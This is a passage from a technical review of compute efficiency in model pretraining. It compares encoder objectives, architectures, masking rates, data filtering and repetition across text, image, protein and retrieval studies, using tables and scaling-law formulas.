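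At the largest size, ELECTRA scored 89.0 with 7.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, while RoBERTa needed 3.2 × 10^21, about 4.5 times as much, to reach 88.9, though the two trained on different text. Clark and colleagues noted that their own large BERT did worse than a RoBERTa run with similar compute, which scored 87.9, and suggested that their BERT needed more tuning. ELECTRA's lead is 1.8 points over their BERT but 1.1 over that RoBERTa run.

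The ELECTRA paper trained variants of the base model to find the source of the gain. The full model scored 85.0. When it learned only from the 15% of positions that BERT learns from, it scored 82.4, barely above BERT's 82.2. A version of BERT that predicts the identity of every token, after a small model has filled in the masked ones, scored 84.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from every position, which added almost no compute.

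### One graphics card for one day

In *Cramming* (2022), Geiping and Goldstein set a much smaller budget, training an encoder from scratch on one graphics card for 24 hours. They could use any text but no help from existing models, and preparing the text did not count towards the budget. Their fastest card could perform at most 13 × 10^18 operations in that time, compared with 680 × 10^18 for BERT's original run. *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021) had allowed a day on a server with eight cards, at about $50 to $100 a run, and had kept BERT's original text.

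Geiping and Goldstein found that nearly every transformer they tried ended at about the same loss, although they had expected smaller or unusual designs to do better on so little compute. Larger models learned more from each token, but smaller ones processed more tokens in a day, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Making each training step faster without shrinking the model did help, for example by removing the constants that each layer adds to its output. They also matched the learning-rate schedule to the one-day budget and switched off dropout, which randomly disables units to stop a model memorising its data, because memorising was not a danger with a single pass over the text.

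Selecting and ordering the training text more carefully also improved accuracy, without increasing the number of tokens the model processed. The model scored 79.1% on MNLI when trained on a subset of the C4 web collection. Removing sequences that the tokenizer compressed poorly, such as leftover web code, raised this to 79.9%. Putting sequences made of common tokens first raised it to 81.4%, and selecting from a larger pool raised it to 81.9%.

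To measure each group of changes, they returned one group at a time to BERT's original recipe.

| Version | GLUE |
|---|---|
| All improvements | 78.6 |
| Original text | 77.3 |
| Near-original training settings | 78.1 |
| Near-original architecture | 76.7 |
| BERT-base with its full original training | 80.9 |

Architecture contributed 1.9 points, text 1.3 and training settings 0.5, but these figures understate how much the changes depend on each other. With exactly the original training settings, the score fell to 50.2 because those settings suit a far longer run. The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic comparison, in which BERT's normal recipe scored 52.2 when stopped after one day.

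Geiping and Goldstein then ran the same recipe with 16 times the compute. The GLUE score rose only from 78.6 to 79.8, or to 80.6 after they removed a limit on the size of updates. Accuracy on MNLI improved by more than two points and matched that of RoBERTa's base model. The score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, hardly changed. The text collection was too small for this budget, so the run repeated it, which may partly explain the small gain.

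### ModernBERT and the French experiment

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, with a newer architecture, a new tokenizer and a higher masking rate of 30%. Its base model scored 88.4 on GLUE, against 84.7 for BERT, 86.4 for RoBERTa and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3. DeBERTaV3 is a 2021 encoder that uses ELECTRA's objective and handles a word's meaning and position separately.

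The ranking changed on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, where ModernBERT scored 41.6, BERT 38.9 and DeBERTaV3 only 20.2. DeBERTaV3 was trained with ELECTRA's objective, which saved a lot of compute on classification but seems to produce poor starting points for search. The comparison does not isolate what made ModernBERT better, because every ingredient had changed at once. Warner and colleagues could fairly safely attribute one gain, ModernBERT's lead on code search, to its training data, because it was the only model in the comparison that had trained on code.

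Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, separated the effects of architecture and training text. They trained one French ModernBERT on the same public collection of 275 billion tokens used for existing French versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, and another on a trillion tokens of filtered, deduplicated text. Each ModernBERT processed a trillion tokens, so training made more than three passes over the first model's text and one pass over the second's. Scores are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

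| Design | Text | Finding names | Question answering | Sentence inference | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original | 92.0 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 2,100 |
| DeBERTaV3 | Original | 93.4 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 2,700 |
| ModernBERT | Original | 92.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 1,300 |
| ModernBERT | Filtered | 91.8 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 1,300 |

Trained on the same text, DeBERTaV3 beat ModernBERT on every test, although it passed over the text only once. ModernBERT processed about 7.5 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, partly because of software optimisations that did not yet exist for DeBERTaV3. Antoun and colleagues give no scores at equal GPU-hours, but ModernBERT's named-entity recognition scores levelled off early, so doubling its training would probably not have closed the gap on that task.

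ModernBERT reached its plateau sooner on the filtered text, which saved compute, but its final scores barely changed. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the tests may be saturated, meaning too easy to measure further improvement, but DeBERTaV3 scored one to two points higher on the same tests. It is more likely that ModernBERT had already learned most of what its design and objective could extract from text. Nobody trained DeBERTaV3 on the filtered text, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have gained more from better text than ModernBERT did.

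Studies in other languages show how easily such comparisons go wrong. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) tried to be fair by training RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT designs on 100 billion tokens each, but its ModernBERT recipe ran about twice as fast, so training times were unequal. *moBERTo* (2026) took three existing models and trained each further on the same 60 billion tokens of Portuguese. ModernBERT did best at reordering search results, scoring 0.50 against 0.40 and 0.42. But the models had different earlier training, which for ModernBERT covered 2 trillion tokens, so the gap may not come from the architecture. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) points out that an earlier Icelandic study could not show whether starting from a multilingual model helped, because that model also differed in vocabulary, text, size and training length.

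### Where more training stops helping

Antoun and colleagues saw a plateau at a trillion tokens. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens and tested saved copies along the way. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and search scores showed no significant gain after the first test, at 275 billion. The loss kept falling throughout, so a lower loss did not indicate better representations for encoders at this scale. The accuracy of a text generator with 1.7 billion parameters after instruction training kept improving with more pretraining, while the encoder's levelled off.

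Larger models still scored higher. With 15% of tokens masked, Park and colleagues' encoders scored 88.9 on GLUE and 43.8 on BEIR at 150 million parameters, 90.2 and 46.0 at 380 million, and 91.8 and 47.4 at 1.3 billion.

Changing the share of masked tokens also changed the scores, but in opposite directions on the two kinds of task. These results are for the 150-million-parameter model.

| Test | 6% masked | 15% masked | 30% masked | 50% masked | 5% and 50% mixed, with separate output layers |
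|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| BEIR | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.1 |

Earlier studies had recommended more masking for larger models, but those studies used only 10 to 100 billion training tokens. Models learn faster with more masking, which matters most when compute is limited. Park and colleagues gave the runs with little masking up to five times as many tokens because those runs learn slowly. The advantage of 6% masking on GLUE was therefore not measured at fixed compute, and a team with a small budget could reasonably choose a higher rate.

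In the same experiments, Park and colleagues trained the BERT and ELECTRA objectives to saturation, altering the same share of tokens for each. ELECTRA's lead on classification was largest when about 15% of tokens were altered, the rate both models originally used, and shrank at much lower and higher rates. Part of ELECTRA's original gain may therefore reflect BERT's choice of masking rate.

The final UltraBERT models were also trained to imitate the predictions of a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder. In a separate test with 15% masking, this training raised a 380-million-parameter model's GLUE score from 90.2 to 90.8. The 2 trillion tokens reported for UltraBERT don't include the compute used for the larger encoder. UltraBERT's lead over ModernBERT at similar size, 89.5 to 88.4 on GLUE, therefore combines the effects of a new objective, a different text mixture and uncounted compute.

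Next-token prediction, the objective of text generators, may also make better use of each token, since it computes a loss at every position. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that, with about 100 billion training tokens, next-token training followed by masked training beat masked training alone. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained encoders and generators with the same recipe and found encoders stronger at classification and search. Further training either kind with the other's objective did not easily remove the difference. An encoder may therefore benefit from being trained first as a generator, but a short period of masked training afterward is probably not enough to convert it.

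### What a doubling of compute bought

Dividing each GLUE gain by the number of compute doublings used to achieve it allows a rough comparison of these experiments. It is only rough because the studies fine-tuned their models differently and a point is harder to gain when the score is already high.

| Change | Compute | GLUE gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5: twice the size, twice the steps | 4 times | 2.9 | 1.5 |
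| T5: more steps only | 4 times | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| UltraBERT study: 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 8.7 times | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa: more steps only | 5 times | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| T5: more tokens only | 32 times | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Cramming: more training only | 16 times | 1.2 | 0.3 |

By this measure, ELECTRA's gain of 2.9 points at BERT-base size, with no extra compute, equaled the gain from two to three doublings of compute used for a larger model, or from more doublings used for longer training. No other change in these studies improved classification as much at equal compute, although evidence from DeBERTaV3 suggests that ELECTRA's objective makes the representations worse for search. After the change of objective, a larger model was the best use of extra compute. Adding distinct text helped least, by 0.1 points in RoBERTa, because these encoders already had more text than they could use.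 On Geiping and Goldstein's tiny budget, choosing and ordering the text added 1.3 points, more than changes to the training settings but less than changes to the architecture.

The scale also allows a rough split of the 3.8-point gain from BERT to the first RoBERTa run. At 0.4 to 1 point per doubling of compute, 3.4 times the compute would account for 0.7 to 1.8 points, leaving 2 to 3 for better settings. ModernBERT's 3.7-point gain over BERT can't be split this way, because its developers changed the text, the architecture and the training recipe together and trained on about 15 times as many tokens.

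## Evidence from images, proteins and document search

RoBERTa and similar text encoders gained little from extra text because they already had more than they could use. Image researchers started with too little data. Between 2012 and 2017, their networks grew and their chips became more powerful, but ImageNet, their standard training set, stayed at about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used 300 million web images from Google, 250 times as many as in ImageNet. An algorithm had labelled the images, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to look for the same patterns everywhere in it, and fine-tuned them on other tasks, such as finding the objects in a scene. The detection score rose by about the same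 amount with each tenfold increase in images. Larger networks gained more from the bigger set, 3 points for a network with 152 layers against 1.9 for one with 50.

Training made four passes over every subset, so 300 million images took 30 times as much compute as 10 million. The paper's tables still allow a rough comparison at similar compute, because the 101-layer network always processed 32 images per step.

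| Training images | Passes | Steps | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | about 150 | 5 million | 34.5 |
| Web images, 30 million | 4 | 3.8 million | 31.9 |
| Web images, 300 million | 1.3 | 12 million | 35.0 |
| Web images, 300 million | 4 | 36 million | 36.8 |

Training on 25 times as many distinct images as ImageNet contains, for three quarters as many steps, gave a lower score than training on ImageNet. The full web collection was half a point ahead after 2.4 times as many steps as ImageNet, and most of its eventual lead came from training for longer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the web images, since ImageNet's labels are cleaner and the web runs stopped well before the end of their planned schedule. Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data for similar reasons. Even so, the logarithmic gain came from more data and more compute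 together.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a later Google paper, replaced the 300 million images with a newer collection of nearly 3 billion and kept everything else the same, including the training length. The resulting model was better, and the improvement appeared before the first pass over the smaller set was complete. Up to that point both models had seen equally many images and no repeats, so the number of distinct images cannot explain the early gain. The mixture of images and the finer labels (about 30,000 categories instead of 18,000) are more likely causes.

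### Convolutional networks and transformers at equal compute

A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, for example that neighbouring pixels belong together. A vision transformer has very few and must learn such regularities from examples. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested how much data that takes by training both kinds of network on 9, 30, 90 and 300 million images from the same web collection. A small transformer that ran slightly faster than a standard 50-layer convolutional network did much worse with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. The learning curves therefore cross, as they did in Banko and Brill's experiments.

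Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared transformers and convolutional networks at equal compute, with all 300 million images available. The transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute to reach the same average accuracy on five tasks. The gap was larger in the paper's comparison with the best published models. One transformer reached 87.8% on ImageNet after 680 core-days, while a large convolutional network reached 87.5% after 9,900, about 15 times as many. But the published models also differed in optimizer, schedule and other settings, so the controlled figure of 2 to 4 is a better estimate of the architecture's contribution.

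Even that advantage shrank against a stronger convolutional baseline. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argued that many comparisons had used weak ones. They trained NFNets, a convolutional family from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images with compute budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours. They left the design unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate. For the transformers, they used published accuracies and estimated the training time on the same type of chip.

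| Model | Type | Core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The compute ranking depends on the hardware, though the differences are small either way. NFNets were designed for this chip, and on the previous generation the largest one would take about 250,000 core-hours, against 210,000 and 230,000 for the two transformers that need less compute. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had similarly found, at a smaller scale, that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat transformers of similar size after pretraining on a large image collection.

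Large-scale pretraining made a much bigger difference than architecture. The best NFNet trained on ImageNet alone scores 86.8%, while the two architectures differ by only a fraction of a point at scale. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most once a design is sensible. Their runs don't show that data matters more than compute, though. As compute grew, the best model size and the best number of passes over the data increased at the same rate, much as in Chinchilla's law. Above roughly 5,000 core-hours, the best run used each image more than once, even with 4 billion images available.

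### Learning from images without labels

Image models can also learn without labels. CLIP learns by matching web images to their captions. Self-distillation uses images alone. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that sees a different view of the same image, and the teacher also changes during training. CLIP had long been better at answering questions about pictures, but it had also trained on billions of web images, far more than self-distillation models had used.

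In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and image-only models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images. They froze each image model, connected it to a language model and scored the pair on 16 question-answering benchmarks. CLIP's scores levelled off at about 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook CLIP at 5 billion. Much of CLIP's earlier lead had therefore come from data and model size. Both methods used the same number of images, but their FLOPs per image differed.

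Their filtering experiment comes closer to holding compute fixed. Four 2-billion-parameter models each processed 2 billion images, repeating images when the collection had fewer.

| Method and images | Share kept | Average | Charts and text in images | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, all images | 100% | 50.8 | 26.8 | 72.8 |
| Image-only, images containing any text | 50.3% | 53.4 | 33.2 | 73.0 |
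| Image-only, charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 53.7 | 40.4 | 70.7 |
| CLIP, all images | 100% | 53.0 | 36.1 | 72.2 |

The strictest filter left about 26 million images, which the model saw about 77 times each, and still produced the highest average score. But charts and text make up a quarter of that average. On the other three categories combined, the strictest filter lowered the score by 0.7 points, while the mild one raised it by 1.3. Choosing images for a task helped that task a lot, and mild selection helped more broadly.

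The comparison between the 7-billion-parameter model and DINOv2, an earlier self-distillation model about a seventh of its size, also depends on the task. The larger model was trained on 8 billion web images, and DINOv2 on 1.9 billion drawn from a curated collection that resembles the classic vision benchmarks. At the same image resolution, the larger model scored 59.9 to DINOv2's 47.9 on questions about pictures. On a test of labelling every pixel, with only a simple output layer added, it scored 42.6 to DINOv2's 49.0.

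Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent showing a model more distinct images or repeating fewer of them. They used one model design in the main experiments and measured the budget in images processed. They compared each of seven image collections with random subsets of it. To score the representations, they labelled each new image by a vote among the labelled images with the closest vectors (its nearest neighbours). The last column gives the subset's accuracy minus the full collection's, in percentage points.

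| Collection | Random subset | Images processed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 1.5% of 51 million | 200 million | +3.11 |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 6.25% of 11 million | 300 million | +1.13 |
| Ego4D (first-person video) | 6.25% of 38 million | 400 million | +1.10 |
| YFCC15M (web photographs) | 6.25% of 15 million | 50 million | +1.44 |
| ImageNet (objects) | about half of 1.3 million | 100 million | −4.65 |

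Satellite images show the same places repeatedly, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a small random sample covers most of what such a collection contains. ImageNet was built to cover many kinds of object, so halving it loses real variety. But when the budget allowed for processing only 20 million images, training on half of ImageNet beat training on all of it by 0.93 points.

Redundancy explains why a subset might do as well as the full collection, but not why it does better. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that subsets may leave out unhelpful images, though their experiments could not separate this from the effect of repetition. The training settings, which were the same for every subset size, may also have suited the smaller sets better. The full Maxar run lost 1.63 points between 50 and 400 million images, which a well-tuned run should not do. The advantage also shrank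 from 3.11 points to 0.76 when a trained classifier replaced the nearest-neighbour vote, and each result comes from a single run. The safer conclusion is that this method gained nothing from using 50 million satellite images instead of 750,000. Careful selection added little, since three methods for picking the 750,000 images came within 0.2 points of a random choice at a budget of 50 million.

The choice of objective can matter far more than any of this. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict small images one pixel at a time, as a language model predicts tokens. With 3.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, their best model for classification reached 46.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They report that DINO, a self-distillation method from 2021, reaches roughly 80% with 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, and they project that pixel prediction would need around 10^24 to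 match it. That would give self-distillation a compute multiplier of several thousand at 80% accuracy, though the projection extrapolates far beyond their largest run.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string using an alphabet of about 20 letters. Protein language models learn from these strings, often by predicting hidden letters as BERT does, and biologists use the resulting vectors to predict what a protein does. Two 2024 papers questioned the trend towards larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng et al.) fitted scaling laws to protein data and found diminishing returns from training repeatedly on the standard sequence database. *Protein Language Models: Is Scaling Necessary?* (Fournier et al.) argued that curated data and efficient training can replace scale.

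The main evidence for Fournier's position is AMPLIFY, a model with 350 million parameters. According to *recAMPLIFY* (2026), which builds on its recipe, AMPLIFY matches or exceeds Meta's 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 on a validation measure weighted by how complete each organism's set of proteins is. This is good evidence that the recipe is efficient at modelling sequences, but weaker evidence that the vectors are equally useful in the laboratory. AMPLIFY also changed its data and its training together, so the result does not show which change reduced the compute needed.

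Larger models look better when judged on downstream tasks. *Transfer learning on protein language models improves antimicrobial peptide classification* fed vectors from protein models of many sizes to three simple classifiers that detect short proteins able to kill microbes. Average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Since the protein models were frozen, the gain came from their representations. But the larger models had usually been trained with more compute, so a small model trained with the same amount might have closed part of the gap.

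Too little data can also stop larger models from improving. *ProteomeLM* trained four models, with 5.6 to 328 million parameters, for 210 passes over 160 million proteins from the protein sets of 31,000 organisms. Validation loss improved steadily up to 112 million parameters, but the 328-million model did no better and sometimes did worse. Changing the number of layers and their width didn't help. *ProteomeLM* attributes this to overfitting, since the largest model had about two parameters per protein. The compute-optimal split implies that a team in this position needs more sequences before a larger model will help.

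### Document search

Search systems often use dense retrieval, in which an encoder turns the query and every document into vectors and the system returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Developers usually start from a pretrained encoder and fine-tune it on queries paired with relevant passages. Because these pairs are scarce, developers reuse each one many times. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, asked whether a fixed fine-tuning budget is better spent on a larger pretrained model or on more distinct pairs.

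They fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes, with 0.5 to 86 million parameters outside the embeddings, on seven amounts of data, from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs. Each of the 35 runs continued until its loss on a fixed test collection passed its lowest point, and they recorded that minimum. Two formulas fit the results well. With N for the parameters and U for the number of distinct pairs, the additive law, which has the same form as Chinchilla's, is

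loss = 54.89 / N^0.31 + 20.41 / U^0.36

and the multiplicative law is

loss = 100.28 / (N^0.161 × U^0.206)

The additive law explains 96% of the variation and the multiplicative law 99%, but they lead to opposite recommendations for allocating compute. Larger models reached their minimum loss in fewer steps, and more pairs required more steps, so the compute needed grew as N^0.494 × U^0.923. Under the multiplicative law, the loss falls as C^−0.326 (0.161 divided by 0.494) when compute goes to model size and as C^−0.223 when it goes to more pairs. The exponent for model size is 1.46 times as large, so extra compute is always better used there, and there is no best split. Under the additive law there is a best split, because a large model trained on few pairs is limited by the data term.

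Fu and Zhan chose a case where the two formulas lead to different choices. By the additive law, BERT-Medium (26 million parameters) should be trained on about 41,000 pairs. The same compute would train BERT-Base (86 million parameters) on about 22,000 pairs, which is a worse choice under that law. The nearest runs in their grid had 40,000 and 20,000 pairs, and the first two rows show what each formula predicts for those runs.

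| | BERT-Medium, 40,000 pairs | BERT-Base, 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss by the additive law | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Loss by the multiplicative law | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Measured loss | 0.720 | 0.690 |

BERT-Base, the larger model, reached a lower loss than BERT-Medium with half the data, as the multiplicative law predicted. The margin is small, though. BERT-Base used 8% more compute, and the law predicts that using 8% more compute for extra pairs would have lowered BERT-Medium's loss by about 0.012. Changing only the learning rate moved BERT-Medium's minimum loss at 40,000 pairs by up to 0.021. The whole grid gives stronger evidence, since the law predicted the losses of model sizes left out of the fit with an average error of 3.3%.

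The advice must fail at some point, since taken to the extreme it implies that an enormous model fine-tuned on a handful of pairs beats everything else. It also ignores the compute used for pretraining, so the result applies only to fine-tuning budgets. That is reasonable for a team that downloads BERT-Base for free, but a team that had to pretrain its own encoder would need to count that compute too.

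### When lower loss does not mean better representations

Across Fu and Zhan's 35 document search runs, lower loss almost always went with better search results. The minimum loss had a rank correlation of about −0.996 with each of four measures of search quality. The loss rewards picking the right passage from many wrong ones, which is nearly the search task itself, whereas most pretraining objectives are further from the tasks people care about.

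*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) scaled model size, data and compute one at a time. Pretraining loss fell in all three experiments, but downstream performance did not always improve. Larger models tended to do better on downstream tasks. More data typically helped between 0.7 and 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank and some results got worse. The same drop in loss therefore improved downstream results more when it came from a larger model than when it came from more tokens.

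Smith and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their convolutional networks. At a fixed pretraining budget, the run with the lowest validation loss was not always the most accurate after fine-tuning. Slightly larger models trained for slightly fewer passes over the data consistently did better after fine-tuning, perhaps because a larger model has more room to adapt to a new task. Similarly, the loss of text encoders kept falling long after their scores had levelled off.

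A team that picks its model size by loss may thus pick the wrong size for its purpose. Yan and colleagues measured how far off that size can be for their pixel models. At each of five compute budgets, they searched for the model size with the lowest prediction loss, the size with the highest classification accuracy, and the size that best completed the bottom half of an image from the top half.

| Criterion | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
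|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | C^0.55 | C^0.45 |
| Classification | C^0.56 | C^0.44 |
| Completing images | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |

Loss and classification accuracy favor almost the same balance of model size and data, and the loss is a poor guide only for image completion. The exponents for classification and completion are close, but the gap between the best models grows with compute. Projected to 10^24 FLOPs, the best model for classification has 40 billion parameters and trains on 4 billion images, while the best for completion has 10 billion parameters and trains on 16 billion images. These fourfold differences are only indicative, because the projection uses thousands of times more compute than the largest run. The fits were accurate over a shorter extrapolation, where a model trained with five times the compute of the fitted runs reached 46.41% on ImageNet, against a prediction of 46.39%.

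One response is to leave loss out of the forecast. Researchers often predict a benchmark score in two stages, first the loss from the training budget and then the score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two stages compound. They fit the score directly to the training compute C:

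−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. A and α are constants for each benchmark. For example, if a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute should raise the score to 65%, and a hundred times to 76%.

They ran 130 experiments with language models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, but it was 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The constants apply only to the mixture of training text they were fitted on, so a team that changes its data has to fit them again.

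Krajewski and colleagues then split the formula into a term for model size and a term for data:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

The formula's average error was 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit, which included all those with 160 tokens per parameter. It has the same form as Chinchilla's without the floor term, so the same derivation gives the best way to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens for a particular benchmark. That split may differ from the one that gives the lowest loss.

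## How data quality and repetition change the answer

Scaling laws treat all tokens as alike, but Fan and colleagues' image models scored higher on average after many passes over a small selection of images than after one pass over all of them. Results like this support a fourth view of what drives gains at fixed compute, that the choice of data matters more than the amount available. A token of spam takes as much compute as a token from a textbook, and the web holds far more text than most training runs can use, so most teams have to choose what to train on.

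### How filtering works

To turn web pages into training text, a program first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. Simple rules then discard spam and other obvious junk, and deduplication removes copies. A classifier, a small model that scores pages, can pick out the best of what remains. Developers may then mix in other sources, such as Wikipedia, books or code.

Researchers used to test these steps with different models and budgets, so it was hard to tell which ones helped. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that fixes the model, training recipe and compute at each scale and varies only the data. Participants choose their training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The scales range from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters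 trained on 276 billion tokens. The main score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

Even the method of text extraction affected scores. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text and 24.1 when trained on text from a stricter extraction program. Li and colleagues compared two deduplication techniques. MinHash reduces each document to a short fingerprint that similar documents share, while a Bloom filter stores a compact record of earlier passages so that a program can drop later copies. The resulting models scored within 0.2 points of each other.

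Methods for scoring pages differed more. These results are also for 1.4 billion parameters.

| How pages were selected | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank (how likely other pages are to link to them) | 26.1 |
| Classifier working on learned representations of the text | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
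| fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs | 30.2 |

The winning classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The choice of good examples had a large effect on the score. In runs with 6.9 billion parameters, using instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a forum for simple explanations, gave 41.0, while using Wikipedia gave 35.7. Stricter selection also helped. Keeping the top 10% of pages gave 41.0, compared with 38.7 for the top 20%.

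Mixing in Wikipedia, books, forum answers, scientific papers and code helped the weaker web collections, raising one's score from 23.7 to 25.9. The same additions lowered the best-filtered collection's score from 31.1 to 29.9. The extra sources were apparently better than average web text but worse than well-chosen web text.

### What better text is worth in compute

Li and colleagues compared their best collection, DCLM-Baseline, with FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web collection, by training models of the same size on each.

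| Training text | Test | 138 billion tokens | 276 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Main score | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Main score | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | MMLU exam questions | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | MMLU exam questions | 38.3% | 50.8% |

Switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline raised the main score by 5 to 7 points, while doubling the compute raised it by 3 to 5. On both tests, DCLM-Baseline with half the compute beat FineWeb-Edu, so its compute multiplier was above two. FineWeb-Edu was already carefully filtered, so the gain over ordinary web text would probably be larger. Better data also partly explains a less controlled result, in which a model trained on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat Meta's Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU, using about a seventh of the compute.

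The size of these gains depends on which tests are used. Most of the 53 tasks in the full suite are language understanding and question answering, and the classifier favoured pages that resemble questions with helpful answers, so it may have partly selected text that suits the tests. Copied test questions do not seem to explain the gain, because removing text that overlapped with MMLU raised the score slightly. The models did less well on code and mathematics. Li and colleagues could not check how much scores vary between runs.

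Small and large models ranked data collections similarly. Across ten ways of choosing data, scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 when the smaller model had 2.8 billion. This makes small data experiments look more useful than Lourie and colleagues expected. Later collections, including Nemotron-CC and the one for the OLMo 2 models, built on the benchmark or its methods.

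However, the benchmark does not test heavy repetition of filtered text. At each scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the run needs, so even a very strict filter leaves roughly enough for one pass. DCLM-Baseline kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, and a run with a much larger budget would have to repeat that text.

### Where strict filtering stops paying

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, and on the 10% of those pairs that a popular filter scored as the best matches between image and caption. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the models that used the filtered data were 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million pairs, the models that used the unfiltered pool were better. By then, a model using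 the filtered data had been trained on each pair about 35 times.

The best filtering strictness changed with the budget. At 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million pairs, the order reversed. Goyal and colleagues train separately on each subset to estimate how useful it is at first and how quickly that usefulness fades with repetition. They can then predict which combination of subsets suits a given budget without training on every combination. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the best subset depends on the task and the budget.

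The figure of 450 million doesn't apply to language models. CLIP training compares every image with many captions, so a larger pool offers disproportionately more comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal might come later with more data. CLIP models also routinely make 30 to 40 passes over their data, while language models rarely make more than four. To find where the reversal happens for text, we need to know how much a model learns from a repeated token.

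### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some on text repeated many times. In one test at equal compute, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than another that made a single pass over 178 billion. Scores on downstream tasks showed no significant difference up to about four passes. Gains continued up to about 16 passes and then faded quickly.

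Muennighoff and colleagues summarised this with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same result:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth about 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

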